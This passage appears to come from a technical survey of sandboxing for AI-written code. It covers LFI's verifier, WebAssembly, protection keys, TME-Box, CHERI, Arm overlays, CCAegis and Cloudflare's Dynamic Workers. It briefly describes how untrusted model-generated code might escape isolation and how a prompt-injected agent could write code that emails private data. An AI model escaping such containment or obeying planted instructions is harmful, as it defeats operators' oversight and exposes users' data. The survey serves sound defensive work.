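### Why the compiler needs no trust

The verifier checks the finished machine code, so its verdict doesn't depend on what produced it. Google modified the GCC compiler to follow the rules, but if a compiler bug left out a mask, the verifier would reject the program. It would also reject code from a language model that broke the rules, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. Even a model that submits thousands of variants can escape the sandbox only if the verifier, the runtime or the processor has a flaw.

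Native Client's verifier had fewer than 600 C statements and checked about 30 megabytes of code a second. It comes much closer than a whole compiler to the small, testable mechanism Anderson demanded. But the verifier must interpret every instruction exactly as the processor does. Random testing revealed critical defects in early versions, and one unusual use of instruction prefixes made a processor hang until someone switched it off. Yee and colleagues then allowed only known, useful prefixes. Entrants in a public contest that Google held in 2009 found more bugs, The Register reported.

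Verification shows only that the code will stay in its region and use permitted instructions. The code may still give wrong answers or pass malicious arguments to the runtime. The verifier also rejects most ordinary programs because they lack the guards. The operator can compile AI-written source code with tools that add the guards, but can't run compiled programs from vendors who don't use those tools.

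### Lightweight Fault Isolation on Arm

Yedidia's system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), relies on every instruction on a 64-bit Arm processor being four bytes long. Instructions therefore can't overlap, so LFI needs no bundles or padding. Each sandbox has a 4 GiB region, as in the example above. A program's address space usually has 2⁴⁸ bytes, enough for 65,536 such regions.

LFI reserves five registers and restricts two others:

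| Register | What it always contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| x21 | The base address of the region | Guards add offsets to it |
| x18 | An address in the region | Holds the target of a guarded load, store or jump |
| x22 | A number of at most 32 bits | Holds an offset temporarily |
| x23, x24 | An address in the region | Let one guard cover several accesses |
| sp, x30 | An address in the region | Hold the stack pointer and the return address |

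The basic guard is `add x18, x21, w1, uxtw`. `w1` is the lower 32 bits of register `x1`, and `uxtw` fills the upper bits with zeros before the addition. The program can then load from `x18` safely. This guard takes two processor cycles, but for most loads and stores, LFI can do the same calculation in the access itself, as in `ldr x0, [x21, w1, uxtw]`, which takes no longer than an unguarded load.

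When a program writes to several nearby addresses, LFI guards the first address once, puts it in x23 or x24, and reaches the others with small fixed offsets. These offsets can't exceed 32 KiB, so the 48 KiB of unmapped memory at each end of the region catches any access that goes too far. Jumps with a fixed target can reach up to 128 MiB, so LFI keeps executable code out of the last 128 MiB of each region to prevent a sandbox from jumping into its neighbour's code.

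To call the trusted runtime, the program loads a function's address from a read-only table at the start of its region and jumps to it. The verifier accepts this load only if the jump follows immediately. A neighbouring sandbox can read the table, so the operator must not store secrets there.

The verifier reads the code once and checks each instruction against three conditions:

1. The instruction is on a list of safe instructions, which excludes system calls.
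2. If it accesses memory or jumps to an address in a register, it uses a reserved register or a form that cannot leave the region.
3. If it changes a reserved register, it does so only through a guard.

The core of the 2024 verifier had 300 lines of Rust and checked 34 megabytes a second. The verifier also relied on an external disassembler to decode instructions, a dependence Yedidia wanted to reduce. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) describes a newer verifier that has about 400 lines and checks more than 500 megabytes a second. The runtime can also verify code that a program generates while running, before making that code executable.

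### LFI's overhead and its move into compilers

Yedidia measured LFI on 14 SPEC 2017 benchmark programs. Yedidia and Garfinkel later reported SPEC 2017 results for LFI on Arm and 64-bit x86. The table gives the average slowdown compared with unprotected code.

| Processor and year | Loads, stores and jumps | Stores and jumps | Jumps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1, 2024 | 6.4% | about 1% | – |
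| Arm cloud server, 2024 | 7.3% | about 1% | – |
| Arm, 2025 | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 64-bit x86, 2025 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 4.4% |

The worst-affected program on the M1 took 17% longer to run. LFI is much faster on Arm without guards on loads, but untrusted code can then read all of the process's memory. That setting is suitable for a monitor that holds policies but no secrets.

The x86 version uses 32-byte bundles again because x86 instructions vary in length. Even its jumps-only setting slows programs by 4.4%. Keeping the base address in the gs register cut the overhead from about 15% to about 7%, because x86 instructions can add that base to an address as part of a memory access.

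In 2024, a separate tool of about 1,500 lines added LFI's guards to a compiler's assembly output. Yedidia wanted to avoid depending on LLVM, a large collection of compiler components, because other SFI projects had become stuck on old versions of it. But LFI has since moved into LLVM, whose documentation describes an LFI target for 64-bit Arm that adds the guards at the very end of compilation, so that they also cover hand-written assembly. This matters for libraries such as the video decoder dav1d, which is 85% assembly. The verifier still checks the result, so the move doesn't add LLVM to the trusted computing base.

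Yedidia (2026) reported in a March talk, also titled *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, that LFI's developers were adding it to LLVM 23, first for Arm and then for x86. They planned to use it in Android's media software. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin were working with Mozilla to put Firefox's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey, in an LFI sandbox. Yedidia and Garfinkel write that both the engine and the machine code it generates would run inside the sandbox, so a bug in the engine's compiler would not expose the rest of the browser.

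### WebAssembly, which trusts its compiler

WebAssembly is the most widely used relative of this approach. It is a portable instruction format in which programs refer to their memory by 32-bit offsets. A runtime checks that a program is well formed, then compiles it to machine code that adds each offset to a base address. To stop accesses outside the program's memory region, the compiler also adds checks or relies on unmapped memory around the region. Yedidia and Garfinkel describe how Firefox uses WebAssembly to isolate libraries for tasks such as font rendering and spell checking. Firefox has done this on all platforms since December 2021.

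WebAssembly restricts calls through function pointers more than LFI does. It checks that the function exists and takes the right types of arguments, while LFI checks only that the target is in the region. WebAssembly's checks and extra compilation steps take time. Yedidia compared several runtimes with LFI on the seven benchmark programs that all of them could run.

| System | Slowdown on Apple M1 | Slowdown on Arm cloud server |
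|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime | 67.1% | 47.0% |
| Wasm2c | 37.5% | 40.7% |
| WAMR | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| Wasm2c with Yedidia's changes | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| LFI | 6.4% | 7.3% |

These figures are for the runtime versions available when the paper was written, so newer ones may do better. WAMR and the changed Wasm2c are faster partly because they omit the WebAssembly standard's guarantee that every access outside the program's memory stops the program.

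The greater difference is that an operator using WebAssembly usually has to trust the compiler, because most runtimes check the program before compilation but don't check the machine code afterwards. LLVM, which several runtimes use, has more than two million lines of code and hundreds of known bugs that make it generate incorrect machine code. Wasmtime's compiler, Cranelift, has about 200,000 lines.

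A compiler bug that may cause an occasional wrong result in ordinary software is more serious in a sandbox, because the author of the untrusted code can look for a program that makes the compiler omit a check or miscalculate an address. That program could then access the monitor's memory even though its WebAssembly form had passed every check. An operator should therefore treat such a bug as a flaw in the sandbox, and fix it by updating the compiler and recompiling every stored program. Until then, running the whole runtime in a separate, restricted process limits the damage.

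Checking the compiled code would remove most of this risk. Researchers have built a verifier for Cranelift's output, but Yedidia describes it as slower and more complex than LFI's because it has to follow the compiler's optimisations. No LLVM-based runtime had a verifier for its machine code at the time.

### Checking every instruction or only one

ERIM's inspection looks only for instructions that could change the protection keys, while LFI's verifier constrains every instruction.

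| | ERIM | LFI |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead while untrusted code runs | None from the keys | About 7% |
| Call across the boundary | 69 cycles on Intel | 74 cycles on Arm |
| System calls by untrusted code | Possible, so they need separate control | Only through the runtime |
| Isolated regions in a process | At most 16 | About 65,000 |
| Special hardware | Protection keys | None |
| Existing compiled programs | Most run unchanged | Need recompilation |

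Wahbe and colleagues gave a formula for deciding when SFI is faster than another method:

saving = (1 − *r*) × *t*c − *h* × *t*d

Here, *t*c is the share of time the program spends crossing boundaries with the other method, and *t*d is the share it spends in untrusted code. The slowdown from the guards is *h*, and *r* is the time of an SFI crossing divided by the time of a crossing with the other method.

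Yedidia and Garfinkel measured 74 cycles for an LFI call on a Pixel 7 phone and 15,770 for a switch between processes, so the ratio *r* is about 0.005. If a program spends 10% of its time switching processes and half its time in untrusted code, LFI would save about 10% of the running time on switches and lose 3.5% to the guards, a net gain of about 6.5%.

LFI is no faster than protection keys, because the crossings take about the same time and LFI's guards add overhead. The crossing times were measured on different processors, so the small difference between them means little. LFI's advantages over keys are that it runs on ordinary hardware, supports many more regions and gives the monitor control of system calls.

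LFI's runtime provides its own version of the Linux system calls and passes many of them to the kernel after simple checks. Untrusted code can't call the kernel directly, so the runtime needs no separate tracer or signal handler to intercept system calls. But the runtime could still become a confused deputy, for instance if it let a program map new memory over the monitor's pages.

SFI's regions are also inflexible. In *TME-Box*, Unterguggenberger, Lamster and colleagues point out that each region must be one continuous block, so the monitor can't give a program access to single objects scattered through memory. It has to copy them into the program's region instead. The 4 GiB size limit excludes programs that need more memory.

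The monitor must be equally careful with data it takes from the region. RLBox, the software that connects Firefox to its isolated libraries, marks all such data as tainted. If a developer uses an image size from an isolated library without checking it, the browser's code doesn't compile. Yedidia and Garfinkel recommend RLBox for LFI too.

Speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong, puts secrets at risk in any shared process. LFI's guards calculate a safe address instead of testing whether an address is safe, so a wrong guess can't skip a check. Yedidia argues that this stops sandboxed code from reading memory outside the sandbox when the processor guesses wrongly while running that code. It doesn't stop sandboxed code from influencing the processor's guesses about the monitor's code, and preventing that requires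 further hardware protection.

SFI and protection keys can also work together. With LLVM's jumps-only setting, LFI controls where the code can jump and which instructions it can use, while the keys protect the monitor's memory. The verifier must then also reject WRPKRU in untrusted code. Yedidia expects a newer Intel feature that restricts jumps in hardware to remove most of this setting's overhead on x86.

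### TRUST: guards for source code, keys for compiled libraries

*TRUST* (Bang, Kayondo and colleagues, 2023) combines SFI and protection keys in another way, to protect Rust programs. Rust programmers can switch off some of the compiler's safety checks in sections marked as unsafe, and they often use libraries written in other languages. TRUST treats the unsafe sections and these libraries as untrusted. It divides memory into a safe region, which only ordinary Rust code can change, and an unsafe region, which all code can use.

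The choice of method depends on what the compiler has to work with:

| Untrusted code | Available as | Protection | Access to the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sections of Rust | Source code | A mask before each store | Read only |
| External libraries | Machine code | Protection keys and call gates | None |

The compiler can easily add masks when it compiles source code. Adding them to a finished library would require rewriting its machine code, which Bang and colleagues rejected because earlier attempts had relatively high overhead. Protection keys work without changing the library. Like ERIM, TRUST must also control the library's system calls and inspect its code for instructions that could change the keys.

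As in PKRU-Safe, a call gate removes access rights while the library runs. The library controls the processor's registers during the call, so it could return with a false stack pointer and make the Rust code use a stack that an attacker prepared. To prevent this, the gate saves the real stack pointer in memory that the library can't change and gives the library a separate stack.

PKRU-Safe uses test runs to find the data that a library needs, while TRUST analyses the source code. TRUST traces each pointer back to the place where the program requested the memory, and puts the data in the unsafe region if untrusted code might use it. Most Rust programs request memory through a few shared functions, so at first nearly all data seemed to come from the same place. TRUST therefore makes separate copies of these functions for safe and unsafe data. If the analysis can't determine whether untrusted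 code might use some data, TRUST puts that data in the unsafe region, which keeps the program working but leaves some data unprotected unnecessarily.

Some ordinary Rust code needs guards too. Many Rust data structures store their own length, which the program uses to check later accesses. If an unsafe section can change that length, it can make trusted code write outside the structure, which is another case of a confused deputy. TRUST finds such writes and adds a check that each one stays in the unsafe region.

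Bang and colleagues report that TRUST slowed 11 widely used Rust packages by an average of 7.55% and a set of 15 by an average of 12.65%. In their comparison, it was more than twice as fast as Sandcrust, which runs external libraries in a separate process.

TRUST assumes that ordinary Rust code is not malicious, and gives it access to both regions. That assumption does not hold for code written by a model or a stranger, which could read the monitor's keys or change its policy even without unsafe sections. To confine all of this code with protection keys, an operator would have to compile it as an external library.

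## Donky, TME-Box and CHERI: other hardware designs

x86 protection keys avoid the overhead of LFI's guards and don't need a continuous block of memory for each sandbox. Their limits are that there are only sixteen of them, that each key covers whole pages, and that any code in the process can change the access rights with WRPKRU. Several research groups and chip designers have tried to remove these limits, either by changing the processor or by finding a new use for a feature it already has.

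### Sharing sixteen keys among more domains

Sixteen keys run out quickly, as Jenny's test with NGINX showed. Cloudflare has only about twelve keys for the many customers' scripts that share a process.

*libmpk* gives a program any number of virtual keys and maps some of them to hardware keys. A program that stays within the mapped domains runs at full speed. When it needs another domain, the library reassigns a hardware key from a domain not in use, and the kernel must rewrite the affected pages' page-table entries. A switch that normally takes one fast instruction then requires a system call, and the delay grows with the number of pages. *Donky* (Schrammel, Weiser et al., 2020) describes this overhead as substantial.

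Reusing keys also creates a security problem, because Linux lets a program free a key while some pages are still tagged with it. If the program later reserves the same key for another domain, code with access to the new domain can access the old pages too. *libmpk* prevents this by managing the hardware keys itself.

A faster remedy combines the keys with the processor's support for virtual machines. The program gets several sets of page tables and can use the same keys for different pages in each set. This provides hundreds of domains, and test programs usually ran at about 95% of their unprotected speed. An option with lower overhead assigns keys to domains at random, so several domains share each key. With fifteen keys, a hostile domain has a one-in-fifteen chance of sharing a key with any particular victim. All these methods depend on PKRU, so the defender still has to prevent untrusted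 code from executing WRPKRU.

Some older processors had far more keys. HP's PA-RISC used 15- to 18-bit identifiers, enough for at least 32,768 domains, and the processor checked four at a time. But only the kernel could load those four, so every switch required a system call.

### Donky: only the monitor can change the rights

Donky makes switches without entering the kernel, but only a monitor that runs as part of the program can make them. Schrammel and colleagues added it to Ariane, an open-source processor design for the RISC-V instruction set. They stored each page's key in ten spare bits of its page-table entry, which gives 1,024 keys. A 64-bit register, DKRU, holds the keys that the running thread may use. It has four slots, each with a key and a bit that blocks writes.

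The uppermost bit of DKRU is the monitor bit. While it is 0, any attempt by the program to read or change DKRU causes an exception. Untrusted code can't set the bit itself, because the processor sets it only as part of a jump to the monitor:

1. The untrusted code calls a function in another domain, or tries to use memory whose key is not in one of the slots.
2. The processor raises an exception, sets the monitor bit to 1 and jumps to the monitor's entry point. Another register contains the address of this entry point, and the program can't change that register either while the monitor bit is 0.
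3. The monitor checks the request. If it approves, it loads the right keys into DKRU and, for a function call, switches to the other domain's stack.
4. The monitor runs a special return instruction, which sets the monitor bit back to 0.

Untrusted code can still jump into the middle of the monitor, since the keys don't control execution. But the monitor bit stays 0 after such a jump, so the code can't change DKRU or access the monitor's data. The processor thus replaces ERIM's call gate and inspection. Untrusted code may contain any instruction, and its pages may be writable and executable at the same time. This makes Donky well suited to just-in-time compilers, which cause extra faults and scans under ERIM.

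System calls on RISC-V also raise an exception, which the processor could send straight to the monitor. In a test of this method, a filter added 30 cycles to a system call. The main prototype used a small kernel module instead. Schrammel and colleagues did not implement signal handling.

The full Donky design ran at 50 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. A second version, for x86, emulates Donky with Intel's keys. The table shows how long a complete call into another domain and back took.

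| Processor | Cycles | Compared with a simple system call |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V Ariane on an FPGA | 2,136 | 2.8 times as long |
| Intel Xeon 4208 | 455 | 2.2 times as long |
| Intel Xeon 8275CL, rented from Amazon | 428 | about a third as long |

The last two rows differ mainly because system calls were much slower on the Amazon machine. Both Donky figures are several times ERIM's 69 cycles. Donky's calls also switch stacks, save registers and check that the caller may enter the domain, while ERIM leaves much of this work to the monitor.

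With one-kilobyte inputs, Donky reduced the throughput of the cryptographic library Mbed TLS by 4% on average, and by 15% for its fastest function. With 16-byte inputs, that function took 2.9 to 4.7 times as long as it did without protection, compared with 42 to 118 times as long when it ran in a separate process.

Schrammel and colleagues also put each isolate of Google's V8 engine in its own domain. An isolate is a separate JavaScript heap and execution state. This required changing 358 lines of V8 and slowed three JavaScript benchmarks by at most 2% on the Intel machines. To simulate a successful attack on the engine, they gave scripts functions that could read and write any address. All attempts to change memory outside the isolate's domain failed. However, every domain can access memory with key 0, so an operator would have to assign other keys to everything outside V8 that needs protection.

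The x86 results show Donky's speed but not its security, because Intel's processors have no monitor bit and hostile code could still run WRPKRU. Schrammel and colleagues proposed adding two instructions to x86, one to enter the monitor and one to leave it. On RISC-V, their changes increased the processor's logic by less than 2%. But the complete design has run only on the FPGA prototype, so an operator can't use it to protect a server today.

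### TME-Box: encryption keys as sandbox boundaries

Unterguggenberger and colleagues looked for a way to get more domains from processors already on sale. Recent Intel server processors have a feature called TME-MK, which can encrypt data on its way to the memory chips with a different key for each virtual machine. Each page-table entry includes the number of the encryption key. The processor can also store a 28-bit check value with each 64-byte line of memory. If a program reads the line with the wrong key, the check value doesn't match and the processor raises an exception.

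TME-Box gives each sandbox in a process its own memory encryption key. It maps the same physical memory into the process once for each sandbox, at a different virtual address and with that sandbox's key. Two sandboxes can therefore have addresses for the same line of memory, but only the sandbox whose key encrypted the line can read it.

This works only if each sandbox uses its own addresses, and the compiler has to ensure that. It reserves a register for the base address of the sandbox and adds these guards:

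- Before a load or store, the code clears the upper bits of the pointer and replaces them with the sandbox's base address. The base address determines which encryption key the processor uses.
- Before an indirect call, a jump or a return, the code masks the target address so that execution stays in the sandbox's code.
- When the program restores the stack pointer from memory, the code guards the new value. Most accesses to the stack then need no guard of their own.

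The instructions that TME-Box's compiler inserts are much like SFI's guards, but TME-Box can keep data from different sandboxes on the same page. The program can reassign a 64-byte line to another sandbox without a system call by overwriting it using that sandbox's key. Protection keys, by contrast, apply only to whole pages.

TME-Box's encryption protects confidentiality better than integrity. A write with the wrong key causes an exception only when the owner next reads the line. Hostile code can't choose what the owner will read, but it can destroy the owner's data and trigger that exception. A monitor should therefore keep its policies and secrets on pages that TME-Box doesn't map into any sandbox.

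TME-MK allows key numbers of up to 15 bits, enough for about 32,000 sandboxes. The Xeon Gold 6530 that Unterguggenberger and colleagues tested supports only six bits, enough for 63 sandboxes plus the default key. That is about four times as many as x86 protection keys allow, but the researchers, one of whom works at Cloudflare, think cloud services need thousands.

They measured the average slowdown on programs from the SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks:

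| Register for the base address | Guards on data | Guards on data and code |
|---|---|---|
| gs | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| r15 | 13.4% | 17.7% |

The gs register is faster for the same reason as in LFI. Most of the overhead for code comes from guarding returns, which newer Intel processors could protect in hardware. The web server NGINX lost 1.8 to 8.3% of its throughput with gs and both kinds of guard. Encryption added up to 6.8 nanoseconds when the processor fetched data from the memory chips. The unprotected benchmark runs apparently used encryption too, so the percentages in the table leave out this delay.

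TME-Box runs on commercially available processors but needs an experimental Linux patch from Intel Labs. Its design assumes an attacker who exploits a memory error in a program that the defender has compiled. Machine code supplied by someone else could omit the guards. An operator could compile AI-written source code with TME-Box, but would then have to trust the compiler or add a verifier like LFI's. TME-Box does not cover side channels.

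### CHERI: pointers with limits

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) processors can confine code to capabilities, which are pointers that also contain the bounds of a memory region and permissions, such as reading or writing. The processor checks the bounds and permissions at every access. An ordinary pointer is just a number, so code that uses ordinary pointers can calculate any address and try to use it.

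Code can't forge a capability because each one has a hidden tag bit that marks it as valid. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the capability no longer works. Code can make a new capability from one it already has, but only with the same or narrower bounds and permissions.

A monitor could give an AI-written function a read-only capability for a 200-byte request. The function could read the request in place, but reading past its end or writing to it would cause a fault. The region's boundaries don't have to match page boundaries, and no small set of keys limits the number of regions. There is also no register like PKRU that the function could use to gain access to the rest of memory.

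Developers can use capabilities to divide a program into compartments. A compartment can access only the memory it can reach through its own capabilities. To let one compartment call another, the system gives the caller a sealed capability, which the caller can use to make the call but can't read through or modify. The call then follows these steps:

1. The processor unseals the capability and jumps to a fixed entry point.
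2. Trusted code saves the caller's registers and clears any that might contain capabilities the other compartment shouldn't have.
3. The called function runs with its own compartment's capabilities.
4. On return, trusted code removes leftover capabilities again and restores the caller's registers.

This compartment switch corresponds to a call gate in ERIM. Schrammel and colleagues report that it took about 500 cycles on an early CHERI prototype, which switched through the kernel. They also note that capability systems require large changes to hardware and software. Developers have to recompile programs and fix code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers, and on 64-bit processors each capability is twice the size of a pointer.

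In 2026, most available CHERI processors were for embedded devices. CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small processors in machines and appliances. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced in March that the first ICENI chips had come back from the factory. The chips run at up to 250 MHz and prevent programs from using memory they have freed. A co-founder of the manufacturer, SCI Semiconductor, wrote the announcement. CHERIoT (2025) had said the company would move to mass production in 2026. CHERI Alliance's *ICENI* confirms that this is the first CHERIoT chip, after earlier work on simulators and FPGAs.

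Chip makers could also license CHERI designs from Codasip, a European company. Codasip (2025) announced that EnSilica had licensed an embedded CHERI processor for a chip that EnSilica planned to sell through ordinary distributors. Codasip also had a larger design, the X730, for devices that run a full operating system, and its April 2025 announcement offered developers an FPGA system for trying the design before chips existed. The company decided in April 2026 to concentrate on CHERI and sell its business in simpler processors, according to Harold's *Codasip bets the company on secure compute*.

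None of these products is a server processor. A manufacturer could use ICENI to isolate AI-written control code in a device, but an operator who runs JavaScript or Python for thousands of users would need a much larger chip. A common standard might encourage companies to build one. The CHERIoT project reported in late 2025 that RISC-V International was standardising a CHERI version of its instruction set.

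### Permission overlays on Arm

Arm's closest equivalent to x86 protection keys is the Permission Overlay Extension (POE). Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 To Support Arm's Permission Overlay Extension* reports that Arm added POE to its specifications in 2022, and that Linux uses it to implement the same system calls as x86 keys. Torvalds merged this support into the main Linux source code in *Merge tag 'arm64-upstream'*.

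POE has eight keys, half as many as x86. Three bits in each page-table entry hold the key, and the POR_EL0 register contains four permission bits for each key. As on x86, a program can change this register without a system call. According to Gouly's Linux documentation, the register also controls execution, which the x86 register does not. A monitor could therefore make its own functions non-executable while untrusted code runs, so that a jump into the middle of one would cause a fault.

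But untrusted code can still write to POR_EL0 and restore its access to protected memory. *Complets* (Sartakov, 2026) concludes that POE can serve only as a software fault isolation technique, because it does not separate privileges. The defender has to find and remove the instructions that change the register, as ERIM does with WRPKRU. This is easier on Arm than on x86 because Arm instructions can't overlap.

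Arm has announced POE2, a successor to POE, and *Future architecture technologies POE2 and vMTE* presents it as a way to isolate libraries, language runtimes and freshly compiled code within one application. Arm publishes such specifications before the hardware exists so that software can be ready, and Sartakov has already proposed a programming model for POE2. For now, Linux supports only the original POE, and operators first have to check whether their Arm processor includes it.

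### CCAegis: keeping secrets from the operating system

All the designs described so far trust the operating system's kernel. An attacker who takes control of the kernel can change the page tables and read the monitor's memory. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents CCAegis, a system built for Arm processors that protects a program's cryptographic keys even from an attacker who controls the kernel.

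It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a set of features for running virtual machines that the cloud provider can't inspect. The processor checks each memory access against a granule protection table, which controls access to physical pages. Only the trusted firmware, which has more privileges than the kernel, can change or replace this table.

CCAegis creates one table for the operating system and two for each protected program. Only one of the program's two tables allows access to the memory that holds its keys. The firmware selects this table when the program enters a function that handles keys, and switches to the other when the function ends or calls ordinary code. Each processor core has its own current table, so a thread on another core doesn't gain access at the same time.

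The kernel still manages the program's memory, so it could try to replace the protected pages with pages it can read. To prevent this, the firmware blocks the kernel from changing the program's page tables directly. The kernel prepares its changes in a copy, and the firmware checks them before applying them. The firmware also checks the order and location of the calls that switch tables, so hostile code can't gain access by jumping to one of them.

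To port a program, a developer marks where each secret enters and where it no longer needs protection, for instance after encryption. The compiler then follows the secret through the source code, finds the functions that handle it and adds the switches. Five graduate students tested this on four cryptographic libraries.

| Library | Places marked | Average time, hours | Share of code that handles secrets | Slowdown in tests |
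|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | 13 | 5.5 | 23.8% | up to 75.8% |
| ccrypt | 9 | 2.3 | 20.4% | 4.4 to 5.1% |
| libhydrogen | 6 | 2.9 | 35.3% | 0.3 to 0.6% |
| libxcrypt | 5 | 1.7 | 10.6% | 0.8% |

The highest figure comes from a stress test that only encrypted and decrypted short inputs with wolfSSL. When NGINX used the same library, it lost less than 10% of its throughput with up to 80 simultaneous clients and 42.7% with 350. Entering and leaving a protected function takes about 2,500 cycles because both switches go through the firmware. Liu and colleagues expect less overhead for a program that reads an access token once and rarely uses it, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

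CCAegis removes the Linux kernel, with about 26 million lines of code, from the trusted computing base. The trusted computing base still includes 479,000 lines of firmware and about 1,800 lines that CCAegis adds. It also supports only one protected region per program. CCAegis doesn't check what the untrusted code does with files or the network, so an operator would still need a reference monitor for that.

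Liu and colleagues write that they had no processor with the necessary Arm features. They tested CCAegis's protection on Arm's official emulator and measured its speed on an older development board, using substitutes for the missing instructions and registers. The speed figures are therefore estimates, and CCAegis remains a prototype.

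## Cloudflare Workers: AI-written JavaScript in a shared process

Cloudflare already uses protection keys in a commercial service, Workers, which runs customers' programs on servers in hundreds of locations and puts thousands of these programs in one process. Since March 2026, customers can also use it to run code that a language model has just written. The code arrives as JavaScript or WebAssembly, never as machine code, so the engine that runs it is the first boundary around it, and the keys are a backup in case the engine fails.

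### Isolates and the reasons for sharing a process

Workers run on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and each program gets its own isolate. Because JavaScript can't refer to raw memory addresses, a program can use only the objects in its isolate's heap and those the runtime passes to it. One process can hold many isolates, and a thread can switch between them without changing page tables.

Cloudflare's *Security model* gives the reasons for this design. Every customer's program runs at every location, and some locations have room for only a few machines. Each machine therefore hosts thousands of programs, most of which get little traffic, and can spare only a couple of megabytes for each. One core may switch between thousands of customers in a second, and many programs need less than a millisecond per request. Cloudflare estimates that running each customer in a separate process could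 easily take ten times as much processor time, which is consistent with ERIM's measurements of slow switches.

Cloudflare limits which programs can share a process. It runs several copies of the runtime, called cordons, on each machine and assigns customers to cordons by how much it trusts them. A customer on the free plan never shares a process with an enterprise customer. A program also gets its own process while its developer inspects it with a debugger, because the debugging interface has had less security testing than the rest of V8.

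### Dynamic Workers

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* announced that one Worker could now start others while it runs. The Worker that starts the new code is its parent. A typical run has these steps:

1. The parent asks a language model for code and receives it as text.
2. The parent passes the text to the runtime, together with the functions the code may call and a setting for network access.
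3. The runtime creates a new isolate and loads the code into it.
4. The parent calls the new code and receives its result.
5. The runtime discards the isolate, or keeps it under a name if the parent expects to run the same code again.

Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, write that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a typical container takes hundreds of milliseconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes. The gap in startup time may have narrowed since March, when they made this comparison, because Cloudflare (2026) announced in September that its own containers now start six times faster. The March comparison was with containers in general, so the two figures can't be combined into a new ratio.

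Fast startup also removes the reason to reuse a sandbox for several tasks, because each snippet can run in a new isolate that is then discarded. The published price is $0.002 for each program loaded per day, after the first 1,000 in a month, so a million one-off programs would cost about $2,000 plus processor time. Cloudflare waived this charge at the start of the beta.

The main restriction is the language. Dynamic Workers can run Python and WebAssembly, but small snippets load and run much faster in JavaScript. Varda and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a model can write whatever language the operator asks for. Their argument is convincing for code that mostly connects services, but less so for data analysis, which often needs compiled Python packages.

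### Code Mode

Agents usually call tools one at a time, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to a model. The model outputs a call, and a program runs it and adds the entire result to the model's context before the next step. In Code Mode, which Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, the model instead writes one short program that makes all the calls and returns only the final result.

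For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of Alice's recent messages in a chat room. The generated code fetches the last 1,000 messages and returns only Alice's, so the model never has to read the others. According to Varda and colleagues, converting a set of MCP tools into functions that code can call reduced the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 81%. They describe the functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that states what kind of data each function takes and returns. Cloudflare's MCP server exposes the company's whole programming interface through two tools, one for searching it and one for executing code, and describes both in under 1,000 tokens.

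These savings give developers a reason to run AI-written code at every step of an agent's work. The monitor then has to check a program that may make hundreds of tool calls in a loop, rather than single calls that a person could approve one by one.

### The parent as reference monitor

A Dynamic Worker can affect the outside world only through the functions and network access that its parent gives it. Unlike machine code under ERIM, it can't make system calls itself. If the parent passes in a function that reads a chat room but none that posts to it, the code can't post.

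*Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) describes the parent as a supervisor for the code it loads. The parent is that code's reference monitor, and the functions it provides define the policy. The generated code calls these functions as it would call an ordinary library, but the runtime carries each call across the boundary as a message. Cloudflare's *Bindings* explains that the parent can inspect, change or reject each call before it reaches the real resource. The parent can also divide a database so that each Dynamic Worker can access only its own part.

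The generated code also works with files through a library that Cloudflare supplies, without any access to the machine's file system. The library has functions for reading, searching and editing files, which Cloudflare keeps in a database and a storage service rather than on the server's disk. If one write in a batch fails, the library undoes the earlier ones.

Varda and colleagues recommend such functions over a filter for web requests. A filter has to interpret each request's address, headers and parameters exactly as the receiving service would. A function that performs one permitted operation leaves much less to misinterpret and is easier to test.

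The parent can still become a confused deputy. If it passes the isolate a function that sends email to any address, an agent that follows instructions planted in a web page can write code that emails private data to a stranger, even if the isolate works perfectly. The developer can prevent this by passing in a narrower function, such as one that sends email only to the user.

### Keeping credentials out of the generated code

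Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes two ways to let code use a service without giving it the access token:

- The parent blocks the network completely, so any attempt to open a connection causes an error. The code can reach the service only through a function in the parent, which holds the token. Cloudflare considers this the most secure design.
- The parent sends all the code's outgoing requests through a gateway that the developer writes. The gateway checks each destination, adds the token where necessary and forwards the request. This suits code that uses an existing web library.

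In both cases the generated code never receives the token, so it can't print it, return it to the model or send it to an attacker. The code can still use the token's authority, because every request the gateway accepts counts as the owner's. If the gateway adds the token to all requests for a service, the code can do everything the token allows on that service, including deleting data. The developer therefore has to restrict the operations as well as the destinations.

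The token also remains in the parent's memory. One-off Dynamic Workers usually run on the same thread as their parent, and so in the same process. A flaw that lets code read outside its isolate could expose the token even if the developer made no mistake, so protecting the token also depends on the layers beneath the isolate.

### The V8 sandbox

V8 is large and complicated, and Varda and colleagues acknowledge that it has security bugs more often than typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Because V8 is open source, attackers can study each fix as soon as Google releases it, before everyone has installed it. Cloudflare builds and installs a new version automatically after a person approves it, usually within 24 hours. Google had reduced the same delay for Chrome from 33 days to 15.

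Quick updates don't help against bugs that only an attacker knows about. The V8 sandbox, which Corry and Gupta describe in *Safe in the sandbox*, is designed on the assumption that such bugs exist, and it limits the harm they can do. Many attacks on V8 begin by corrupting an object in the attacker's own heap. For example, a program might reserve 16 bytes for a piece of text, directly followed by an 8-byte pointer to other data. If a bug lets an attacker store 24 bytes of text, the last eight replace the pointer, and the program then reads from an address the attacker chose.

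The sandbox prevents this by storing offsets in place of pointers. When V8 needs an object, it adds a 32-bit offset to a base address:

address = base + offset, where 0 ≤ offset < 2³²

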